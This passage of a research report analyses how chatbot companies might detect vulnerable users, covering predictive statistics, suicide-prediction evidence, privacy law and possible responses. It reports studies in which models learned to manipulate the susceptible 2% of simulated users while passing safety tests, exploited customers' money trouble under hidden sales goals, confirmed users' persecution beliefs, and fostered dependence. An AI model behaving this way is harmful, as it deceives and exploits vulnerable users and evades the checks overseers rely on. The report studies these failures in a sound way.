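| Unaffected | 199,700 | 798,800 | 998,500 |
| Total | 200,600 | 799,400 | 1,000,000 |

A company that flagged every user in a life transition would flag 900 affected users and 199,700 unaffected users. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged users who are affected, is 900 divided by 200,600, or about 0.45%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds that a user is affected are about 1 to 666 before checking for a transition, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives about 1 to 222.

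The sign triples the odds, but they were very low to begin with. At the Unification Church workshops, where about a tenth of the guests joined, about a quarter of those showing a sign with the same likelihood ratio would have joined.

The assumed 20% is close to the earlier rough estimate that 22% of American adults go through at least one transition in a year. No study supports the assumed 60%, which favors the conversion model. Even if every affected user had been through a transition in the past year, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 4.5, because 22% of unaffected users would have been through one too. The positive predictive value would still be below 0.7%.

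This limit applies to any sign that is common among unaffected users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for mental health. If a quarter of unaffected users talk to a chatbot about their feelings, the likelihood ratio for that sign can be at most 4, and if half of them do, it can be at most 2.

Few studies of harm allow a likelihood ratio to be calculated, because most have no comparison group. Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans does. Of the 65 people who thought they had discovered hidden truths through AI, 43 (66%) had a high score for psychosis risk, compared with 198 of the other 781 (25%). That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, for a score that partly overlaps with the belief it is supposed to predict. The ratio of 3 assumed for a life transition is higher than this.

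### Combining signs

Several weak signs can combine into a strong one. Suppose isolation and very heavy use also each occur in 60% of affected users and 20% of others, and the three signs are independent. Someone with all three has 27 times the starting odds of being affected (3 × 3 × 3), or a probability of about 3.9%.

| Who is flagged | Affected people flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
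|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in transition | 900 | 199,700 | 0.45% |
| Anyone with at least two of the three signs | 972 | 103,844 | 0.93% |
| Anyone with all three signs | 324 | 7,988 | 3.9% |

Requiring all three signs makes a flagged person more likely to be affected, but it misses 1,176 of the 1,500 affected people. Requiring any two is better in every respect than using the transition alone.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. Among unaffected people, for example, those in transition would have to be no more isolated than the rest. This is unlikely, because a separation can also leave someone without a confidant and with more free evenings, in which case multiplying the three ratios would count one event three times.

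Suppose each sign still appears in 60% of affected people and 20% of unaffected people, but the signs tend to occur together. If half of the unaffected people in transition are isolated, and 60% of those with both signs use the chatbot very heavily, then 6% of unaffected people have all three signs, compared with 0.8% if the signs were independent. If the corresponding shares among affected people are 75% and 80%, then 36% of them have all three. The combined likelihood ratio is 36 divided by 6, or 6, rather than 27. The company would flag 540 affected people and 59,910 others, a positive predictive value of 0.89%.

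These overlaps are also assumptions, and smaller overlaps would reduce accuracy less. Still, a company that multiplied published ratios together would almost certainly overestimate its accuracy.

### When a flag is worth acting on

At a positive predictive value of 3.9%, about 96 of every 100 people flagged are flagged wrongly. That may still be accurate enough if a wrong flag does little harm and a correct one helps a lot.

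Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is affected, *B* the benefit of the response to an affected user, and *C* its cost to an unaffected one. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which is when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

Suppose that helping an affected user does 100 units of good and troubling an unaffected one does 1 unit of harm. Flagging a group then does more good than harm only if more than 1/101 of its members, or about 1%, are affected. Flagging everyone in transition does more harm than good, because the 900 affected people gain 90,000 units while the others lose 199,700. Flagging only people with all three signs does 32,400 units of good and 7,988 of harm if the signs are independent. If the signs overlap, it does 54,000 units of good and 59,910 of harm, so it narrowly falls short.

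Whether a single sign justifies acting also depends on the base rate. If 0.5% of users were affected, a user going through a life transition would have about a 1.5% chance of being affected, which would be enough to justify acting. The 0.15% estimate of the base rate is too uncertain to show that acting on a transition alone is never justified.

The benefit, *B*, is an average over all affected users, including those who don't take the message's advice. Suppose the message is worth 1,000 units to an affected user who does. If one in ten takes the advice, *B* is 100. If only one in a hundred does, *B* is 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%, which even a user with three independent signs would not reach. Nobody has measured these benefits for chatbot users, and no measurement could settle how much annoyance to many people is acceptable to help one.

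Suspending an account could deprive an unaffected user of paid work, saved conversations and a tool they need every day. If that harm is 50 units and the benefit to an affected user is still 100, the threshold is 50/150, or about 33%. The signs would need a combined likelihood ratio of more than 330, which would take six independent signs with a ratio of 3 each. Only about 70 of the 1,500 affected people would have all six, and so would about 64 unaffected people.

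Suspension may also hurt the people it is meant to help, since losing a chatbot could badly distress someone who depends on it. If suspension does these users more harm than good, it isn't justified, however likely it is that a user is one of them.

At the other extreme, some responses burden users so little that there is no need to flag anyone. If a change benefits each affected user by 100 units and 0.15% of users are affected, it is worth making for everybody as long as each unaffected user loses less than about 0.15 units. Making a chatbot less sycophantic might qualify, if users lose little or nothing by it.

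Human review takes little time per person but is hard to scale. The rule requiring three independent signs would flag about 7.5 million of the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users cited by Morrin and colleagues. Spending ten minutes on each within a week would take about 31,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

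### Fifty years of trying to predict suicide

Psychiatrists have tried to predict suicide and self-harm for about half a century, with better records than any chatbot company has. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, far higher than the ratio assumed for a life transition, but the positive predictive values were only 6% to 17%. The algorithms did no better than traditional questionnaires. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues) reported a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide using those questionnaires.

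Spittal and colleagues also calculated the effect of a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations. The last row below applies the same ratio to chatbot users.

| Population and outcome | Base rate | Positive predictive value at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide within a year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm, suicide within a year | 2% | 17% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm, further self-harm within a year | 16% | 66% |
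| Weekly ChatGPT users, heightened attachment | 0.15% | 1.5% |

A chatbot company that matched the better suicide algorithms could therefore justify a cheap response but not a suspension.

Cho's 2020 study, one of those reviewed, closely resembles the assumed example. It applied an algorithm to health insurance data on 111,843 South Koreans, of whom about 0.1% died by suicide. The algorithm flagged 65.7% of those who died by suicide and 21.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Of the people it flagged, 0.3% died by suicide (the positive predictive value).

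A few algorithms did much better. The one in Coley's 2023 study of American mental health outpatients had a likelihood ratio of about 850, so very strong predictors are possible. Even so, about 86% of its flags were wrong, and it missed 61% of the suicides.

The review also shows that a predictor can look far better in a case-control study than it is, because the researchers decide how many affected people to include. In Edgcomb's 2023 study of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% had harmed themselves, and the algorithm had a positive predictive value of 90%. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 0.15%, that value would be about 1.5%. Chatbot studies could easily mislead in the same way. In a study with four unharmed users for every harmed one, a recent transition with a likelihood ratio of 3 would appear to be right 43% of the time.

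Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, even though 6% to 17% is well above the 1% threshold worked out earlier. Mistakes can do more harm in a hospital, where a high-risk label can lead to admission or close observation, which burdens a patient much more than an unwanted message. A low-risk label can also mean less care for someone who goes on to die. Spittal and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm, treating the risk factors that can be changed, and giving all of them effective aftercare.

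The US Preventive Services Task Force stops short of advising family doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk, but the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. These positions are compatible because suicidal thoughts are more common among psychiatric patients than among people visiting a family doctor, and asking about them takes fairly little effort.

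### Radicalisation and the missing comparison group

Research on risk factors for violent extremism, like the early conversion studies, has mostly lacked control groups. A systematic review found 50 empirical articles, only six of which used them. Even so, practitioners had at least six risk assessment tools to choose from by 2020.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public to find out how common the supposed risk factors for lone-actor terrorism were, and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. Situational stressors, the nearest equivalent of life transitions, were more common among the public. Taken at face value, this result gives stressors a likelihood ratio below 1, so flagging people under stress would have been worse than choosing people at random.

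The comparison probably understates stress among the terrorists. Members of the public answered questions about their own lives, while the information on the terrorists came from an existing dataset, which could easily be missing a divorce or a debt. Other research that Clemmow and colleagues cite points in the opposite direction from the comparison. In one survey, people with less sympathy for violent extremism were less likely to have recently lost someone close to them or experienced a major life stressor. Among 2,879 Flemish adolescents, those who reported committing right-wing political violence were less socially integrated. But sympathy is far more common than terrorism, and a factor that predicts sympathy may not help predict terrorism.

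The clearer differences were that the terrorists more often held moral views that supported crime or violence and more often had contact with extremism. Protective factors were more common among the public. Clemmow and colleagues still conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

The researchers also tested how to ask about sensitive experiences. Some participants answered direct questions, while others reported only how many statements on a list applied to them, so that nobody could tell which ones. A comparison group received the same list without the sensitive item, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimated how common the sensitive experience was. This indirect method produced lower estimates than asking directly, so the researchers preferred direct questions in an anonymous online survey. A similar survey of chatbot users could measure how many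 unharmed users have recently moved, separated or lost a job, replacing the assumed 20%.

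## Which signals a model or product should respond to

Serious harm from chatbots is rare, so any sign that is common in the population flags far more unaffected users than affected ones. The signs most worth responding to are those closest to the harm itself, such as a user's claim that the chatbot has revealed a special mission, rather than more distant ones, such as a recent divorce. A company can also make its chatbot less flattering for everybody without looking for signs, and the evidence on exploitation is a good reason to start with that change.

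### What each sign reveals

A model has access to the current conversation and whatever the product's memory adds from earlier ones, but often not to the time of day. The company has the timestamps, the payment history and, unless the user deletes them, the old conversations. The only information either has about the user's marriage or friends is what the user types.

| Sign | What the model or company sees | How reliable it is | Who would be wrongly flagged | Possible abuse |
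|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disclosed divorce or move | Only what the user mentions | The event is usually real, but the date is often missing and the link to harm is weak | Most people who have divorced or moved | Selling a paid companion to people who are newly single |
| Hours of use at night | Exact times of messages | Precise about use, poor about sleep | Night-shift workers, new parents, travellers | Offering purchases when the user is tired |
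| A claim of a special mission | The user's words, and whether the claim returns | Fairly good if the claim is explicit and repeated, poor for a single message | Novelists, role-players, some religious people | Flattering the claim to keep the user paying |
| Secrecy from a partner | Only what the user mentions | The statement is clear, but the reason for it often isn't | People with a violent or controlling partner | Encouraging the secrecy |
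| "Only you understand me" | The user's words | A direct sign of attachment, or a passing compliment | People who are joking or grateful | Charging more to keep a favourite character |

A user's circumstances are the hardest of these signals to observe. Someone may mention a divorce because they need help with a form, and never say that it happened four years ago. Others ask for a sister, or about a character in a novel. Allan Brooks had no reported life transition in the months before his belief began, so a model checking for one would have found nothing.

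Usage is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Late-night use may come from a nurse on a night shift or the parent of a newborn. AI agents now work through the night on tasks that their owners set before going to bed, so an active account doesn't mean that anyone is awake. The longest daily gap between messages that the user typed might be a better measure. If that gap stays under four hours for a week, the user has not had more than four hours of unbroken sleep that week, unless somebody else shares the account. Nobody seems to have tested this measure, but lost sleep came up in several of the reported cases of psychosis, so a short gap has a more plausible link to harm than total hours of use do.

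A user who claims a special mission may already hold a belief that AI has reinforced, so a product that detects the claim may be catching harm at an early stage, whereas a divorce is only a risk factor for later harm. But the claim has to be sincere, and software is only moderately good at judging that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* compared researchers' labels on 560 messages with those of Google's Gemini. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61. The researchers designed the labels to describe 19 harmed users and did not intend them to be unique to delusional conversations.

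Anthropic's researchers had similar trouble with role-play and jokes. In *Who's in Charge?*, they looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but their classifier also picked up conversations in which the user played the master, and code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

Secrecy from a partner matters because it directly affects the user's outside ties: the person best placed to object doesn't know about the conversations. But a model or product should consider this signal only together with the reason for the secrecy. A woman planning to leave a violent husband has excellent reasons to hide her conversations, and a chatbot that urged her to tell him could put her in danger.

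A user who says that only the chatbot understands them is close to showing one of Anthropic's markers of attachment. Its researchers rated attachment from "none" to "severe". A mild case is a pleasant routine that leaves the user's sense of self-worth intact. In a moderate case, the chatbot has begun to replace other relationships, such as when a user says "you understand me better than anyone". The researchers also rated users' vulnerability. A major life disruption could count as moderate, and "severe" meant something like an acute crisis.

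Vulnerability was much more common than attachment. Of the 1.5 million conversations, 31,222 showed moderate or severe vulnerability, about one in 48, compared with 4,150 for attachment, about one in 360. In 7,200 conversations, Claude's replies had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Even if all of these were among the 31,222 that showed vulnerability, more than three-quarters of that group would have carried no such risk.

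Attachment was also more strongly associated than vulnerability with signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. This somewhat favours responding to signals in the conversation over the user's circumstances. The evidence is limited because the same AI model rated both attachment and apparent harm from the same text, and a user who writes affectionately and at length also gives the model more evidence for its other ratings.

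Isolation was no better as a marker of dependence. Only about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude involved users whose other support had collapsed. Most of the users had some human support, and the chatbot was filling gaps in it. A product that responded only to people with nobody else would miss most of the users who relied heavily on it.

### Whether circumstances should count at all

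The main reason to treat a user's life circumstances as a signal is that they come early. A bereavement may precede any strange belief by months, and during that time a small change in the chatbot's replies might still help. By the time a user writes that they have a cosmic mission, they may already have stopped listening to friends.

Ordinary kindness is also a simpler reason for a chatbot to take account of what users say about their lives. If a man mentions that his wife died in March and then asks for a dinner recipe, a good listener would not suggest a romantic meal for two. Remembering what he said a minute earlier would not be intrusive. A chatbot that ignored such remarks on principle would be a worse listener and might be more hurtful.

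Life transitions, however, have predicted very little so far. Lonely and grieving people may also benefit from chatbots, as the breakup trial and the survey of older adults in Guangzhou suggest. If a chatbot became guarded whenever someone mentioned a death, it would let many of these people down. Users would also learn not to mention their troubles, and the early sign would disappear.

The privacy objection is mostly about how information is used after a user shares it. A woman who tells a chatbot about her divorce has not agreed to let it record that she is lonely and easily influenced. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) notes that AI systems can keep everything a user shares and that companies may use it for targeted advertising. A record of her supposed vulnerability could also leak or be used in a custody dispute.

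A record of a user's vulnerability may not stay accurate. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance with manipulative AI messages varied with the framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency, even when the tasks were comparable. This suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the situation, so a record made in January could be wrong by June.

These arguments are largely compatible because they concern different acts. A model can use a circumstance the user has just disclosed, for the purpose the user had in mind, without the company inferring anything further or keeping a profile. Memory makes this separation harder to maintain, because a product that remembers a divorce to be tactful next week has stored the same fact an advertiser would want. At a minimum, the user should be able to see and delete that record, and the company should keep it away from advertising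 and sales.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in a series of simulations that a model can learn during training to find vulnerable people, a necessary step in exploiting them, without anyone intending it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had been through ordinary safety training. Another AI model played its users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, much as people do in a chat app. The researchers trained Llama towards the replies rated thumbs-up and away from the others, then repeated the cycle. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

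When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users were susceptible, with backgrounds implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% seemed independent and gave better ratings to sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others sound advice.

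The targeting also emerged when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, so the model could evidently use other cues. A recent bereavement might be one if bereaved people rewarded flattery more than others did.

Standard safety tests did not detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but in a task about booking tickets, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

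Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user. A model's stated concern for a vulnerable person is therefore poor evidence that it is treating them well.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers built the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The result matters in practice only if some real users do the same, and Anthropic's study suggests that they do. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower where the user seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret.

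In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had trained the GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that this had weakened a signal that was holding sycophancy in check. Nobody has shown that the updated model flattered susceptible users in particular, and it may have flattered everyone more.

Developers usually train a chatbot against a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, rather than on raw ratings alone. Anthropic's researchers tested one such model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing replies by the model's scores did little to change the share that were disempowering, so it gives a vulnerable user little protection.

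A business can also use a customer's vulnerability against them without training the model, by adding one sentence to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. In one, an airline passenger who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it strongly recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's shortage of money as the reason.

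Jiang and colleagues tested whether the vulnerability itself made a difference by also giving each model the same message with the opposite statement, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They also compared replies with and without the sales goal. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's preferred option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Among the nine open-source models, the sales goal increased this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't.

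Models exploited customers' isolation less. The open-source models did not behave measurably differently when the customer had nobody to talk the decision through with. When models did exploit isolation, they most often presented the chatbot as someone the customer could rely on, which is uncomfortably close to fostering dependence.

The models also differed widely. The newest Gemini model tested showed an increase of about 20 points for both distress and money trouble, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the sales goal. When one customer disclosed being short of money, GPT-5.4-mini used that information in the customer's favour and advised against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

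Jiang and colleagues used fictional customers and measured what the models wrote, but did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that tested whether people followed advice from GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

These findings suggest that refusing to build a vulnerability detector may not prevent exploitation, because a company's model can already pick up the relevant cues from ordinary messages. They also strengthen the case against labeling accounts as vulnerable, because advertisers and sales teams could use the label to target people even in conversations where they hadn't mentioned their troubles. In these experiments, training on approval and hidden sales goals led models to act against users' interests,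 so those practices are the first to restrict.

### The case for responding to no personal signal

A company could avoid most of these problems by making the chatbot safe for everyone. The company would reduce flattery, stop the chatbot from declaring love, and limit how much of an old story the chatbot carries into a new conversation. It would not need to know who was divorced, lonely or ill, so it would not flag anyone wrongly or keep a list of vulnerable people that could be stolen or sold.

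Models are also sycophantic toward people who are not vulnerable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants who read sycophantic replies to imagined conflicts became more certain that they were right. Reducing sycophancy for all users would also have reached people like Brooks, who showed few of the expected risk factors before he began.

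However, developers can't ensure that a model treats everyone alike just by leaving it as it is. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models soften their criticism when a user seems emotional. Without further training, a chatbot may therefore agree more with vulnerable users. Developers could test for this with Jiang and colleagues' method, by sending the same false claim from a calm user and a distressed one and checking that the chatbot corrects both.

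A chatbot has to base some of its responses on what the user says. It must notice a statement of suicidal intent. It must also distinguish a novelist who wants to write a convincing prophet from a man who believes he is a prophet. If it confuses the two, it will spoil the novel or confirm the delusion. A chatbot that was equally reserved with everyone would also lose some of the warmth that lonely people value.

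A company can check the chatbot's own messages and correct harmful replies without deciding whether the user is ill. Anthropic's scale for distorted beliefs mostly rates what Claude wrote, and a reply counts as severe if it confirms a delusional belief. In one group of conversations, Claude answered stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated everyday events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. The company still has to judge whether the user's claim is true, which can be difficult because some people who say a former partner is following them are right.

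Changes that apply to every user should therefore come first, along with checks on the chatbot's own replies. Explicit and repeated statements by a user, such as that they have a mission or can't live without the chatbot, justify an additional response within the conversation. A user's circumstances should affect the tone and relevance of replies, but should not be used to label anyone as a risk. Hours of use are too ambiguous to justify much more than a reminder sent to all heavy users.

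### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has had a section on respecting real-world ties since October 2025. The section discourages language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance, and applies to all users, including those who treat the assistant as a companion. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

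In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI goes further for teenagers by instructing the model to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. To apply such protections, OpenAI began estimating in January 2026 which ChatGPT users are under 18, partly from how long the account has existed and what times of day the person is active. OpenAI thus already infers a personal characteristic from usage. Mistakes in inferring loneliness would be harder to correct, because users have no document to prove they are not lonely, as adults wrongly treated as teenagers do to prove their age.

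Anthropic's policy leaves more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

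This requires Claude to respond to signals in the conversation, because it has to infer when dependence is bad for someone. But Askell and colleagues also describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and warn that a fixed rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person. They tell Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution would make sense when inferring loneliness.

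Asking whether a person would endorse their chatbot use on reflection works better as a test for emotional dependence than for AI-reinforced belief. Someone who is ashamed of spending every evening with a chatbot may agree that it has gone too far. Brooks, in his second week, would probably have defended his hours with ChatGPT as essential to a great discovery. In Anthropic's study, most users who had adopted and acted on a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended.

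Both companies' documents describe intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. The replies that confirmed stories of persecution are one example. The study that found those replies also shows how a company can learn about harm without keeping files on individuals. Anthropic's software rated the conversations and summarised them in groups, and the researchers published no raw messages. They concluded that attachment and vulnerability are worth monitoring, but they used the ratings to study patterns of use, not to intervene with individual users.

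### What the law bans and requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company could break it unintentionally if its model learned to target vulnerable people, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

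The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects lonely users less than its wording suggests. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines accept that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation covered by the ban, but they exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness might still fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques. A long-term psychotic illness could be covered as a disability. The airline passenger's money trouble might also qualify, but a loss of $270 would probably not be the significant harm that the ban requires.

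Data protection law limits how companies can detect vulnerable users, even for good purposes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company generally may not process data about someone's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that these restrictions also cover sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

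Under the GDPR, a note that a user is divorced is ordinary personal data, but a label such as "possible mania" is very likely health data, which has stronger protection, even if the user never mentioned an illness. Recording that a user claims a divine mission could reveal religious belief, which has the same protection as health data. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which might include suspending an account that someone needs for work.

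The United States has no general federal equivalent, and its main health privacy law, HIPAA, usually does not cover consumer chatbots. Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer. It treats health information that a company infers from other data as health data, and requires consent to collect it unless the company needs it to provide a service the person asked for.

New York's and California's AI companion laws mainly require operators to respond to what users say about suicide and how long they talk. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a way to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

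California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, likewise requires companion chatbot operators to have a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. Its three-hourly reminder to take a break applies only to users the operator knows are minors. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue. Neither state requires a company to look for divorce, bereavement or isolation, and neither law mentions delusions.

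China has gone furthest towards requiring companies to judge their users' emotional state. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules requiring providers of human-like AI services to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not make replacing social contact a design goal. A company may therefore have to assess users' dependence in China but need their explicit consent to do so in Europe.

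## What the response should be and how to test it

Researchers have measured in some detail what chatbots write to users who claim a special mission or say they can't live without the chatbot, but they have hardly begun to measure which replies help those users. The table lists responses from lightest to heaviest.

| Response | Condition of the conversion model it acts on | What an unaffected user loses |
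|---|---|---|
| Dropping flattery and claims of sentience | Affective bond and intensive interaction | Some pleasant praise |
| Asking who else knows about the idea | Outside ties | A few seconds |
| Encouraging contact with a particular person | Outside ties | A few seconds, and perhaps some patience |
| Reminding the user to take a break | Intensive interaction | Concentration |
| Limiting memory or session length | Intensive interaction | Continuity in long projects |
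| Alerting a trusted contact | Outside ties | Privacy |
| Ending the conversation | Intensive interaction and affective bond | The use of the tool |

None of these acts on the turning point, because a chatbot can't undo a divorce or a move.

### The lighter responses

Flattery may matter less than accepting a false belief. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same long conversation, in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Each model then answered a set of test messages, such as one about hiding these beliefs from a psychiatrist. Raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the belief. They found little praise from any model and none in several of the most damaging replies, in which the models treated the simulation as fact and reasoned from it.

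The simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* support the same conclusion. When a chatbot repeatedly accepted delusional premises, it was less likely to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In matched conversations without a delusion, a chatbot that accepted the user's premises was slightly more likely to direct them to help (+0.26). A company that only trained its chatbot to stop paying compliments would therefore miss the more dangerous behaviour of accepting delusions.

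When a chatbot claims to be sentient, users become more emotionally attached to it, and Nicholls and colleagues suggest that they also come to treat its output as the testimony of a trusted friend. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, propose presenting chatbots as tools instead. But a chatbot can avoid claiming feelings without constantly announcing that it has none. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius points out that people with chatbot companions already know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it can't gossip or judge. A reminder might make an isolated person lonelier. This is an opinion based on earlier studies, and nobody has yet compared users who get reminders with users who don't.

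Researchers don't seem to have tested asking users who else knows about an idea, but one death shows why the question could matter. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had a therapist, close parents and a best friend, but told none of them about the suicidal thoughts she described to ChatGPT. Her case concerns suicide rather than attachment or false belief.

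If the answer is nobody, the chatbot can encourage contact with a particular person. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 Instant declined and drafted a different one, which said he had been questioning reality and wasn't "okay trying to carry this by myself anymore". Google's Gemini 3 Pro also declined, but it warned Lee that his family might try to medicate him and that this would threaten "us". The best evidence for encouraging contact is indirect. In Li's trial with new students, texting another student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not, but the researchers had arranged the contact. We don't know whether people would contact someone because a chatbot suggested it.

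Break reminders target intensive interaction, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, two weeks without AI assistants made ordinary users only slightly less lonely, so a reminder is unlikely to help them much. It could matter more to someone who has been typing for ten hours, although a person who thinks the world depends on tonight's work will probably dismiss it.

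### The heavier responses

Whether to limit memory depends on the model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from people who had experienced delusions. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages also added about four percentage points to GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies, even after the researchers allowed for the chatbot's earlier behavior.

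Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history made some models worse and others better. On their scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, while GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after only 50 turns. Clearing GPT-5.2 Instant's memory would have removed the evidence it needed to recognize Lee's claims as symptoms, since without the history it tended to interpret them as metaphor or philosophy.

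The two studies reached different results for OpenAI's recent models, perhaps because Nicholls and colleagues wrote pointed test messages for a single fictional user, while Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations of 18 real people, whose warning signs may have been harder to spot. A company would have to test its own model both ways before imposing a limit. It should also be careful with summaries, which some products use to carry information between chats. In *Lost in Delusion*, a model's odds of directing the user to help fell by about 39% when it summarised the conversation before replying. A narrower limit might keep facts about the user's life and discard the chatbot's earlier judgments, such as that the user is a genius, but this is untested.

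Alerting a trusted contact is the most direct way to involve someone outside the chat. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users nominate one person whom it may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. That person has to accept the role. When software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may send an alert, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up but sees none of the conversation. OpenAI has published no results from the scheme, which doesn't cover delusions or dependence.

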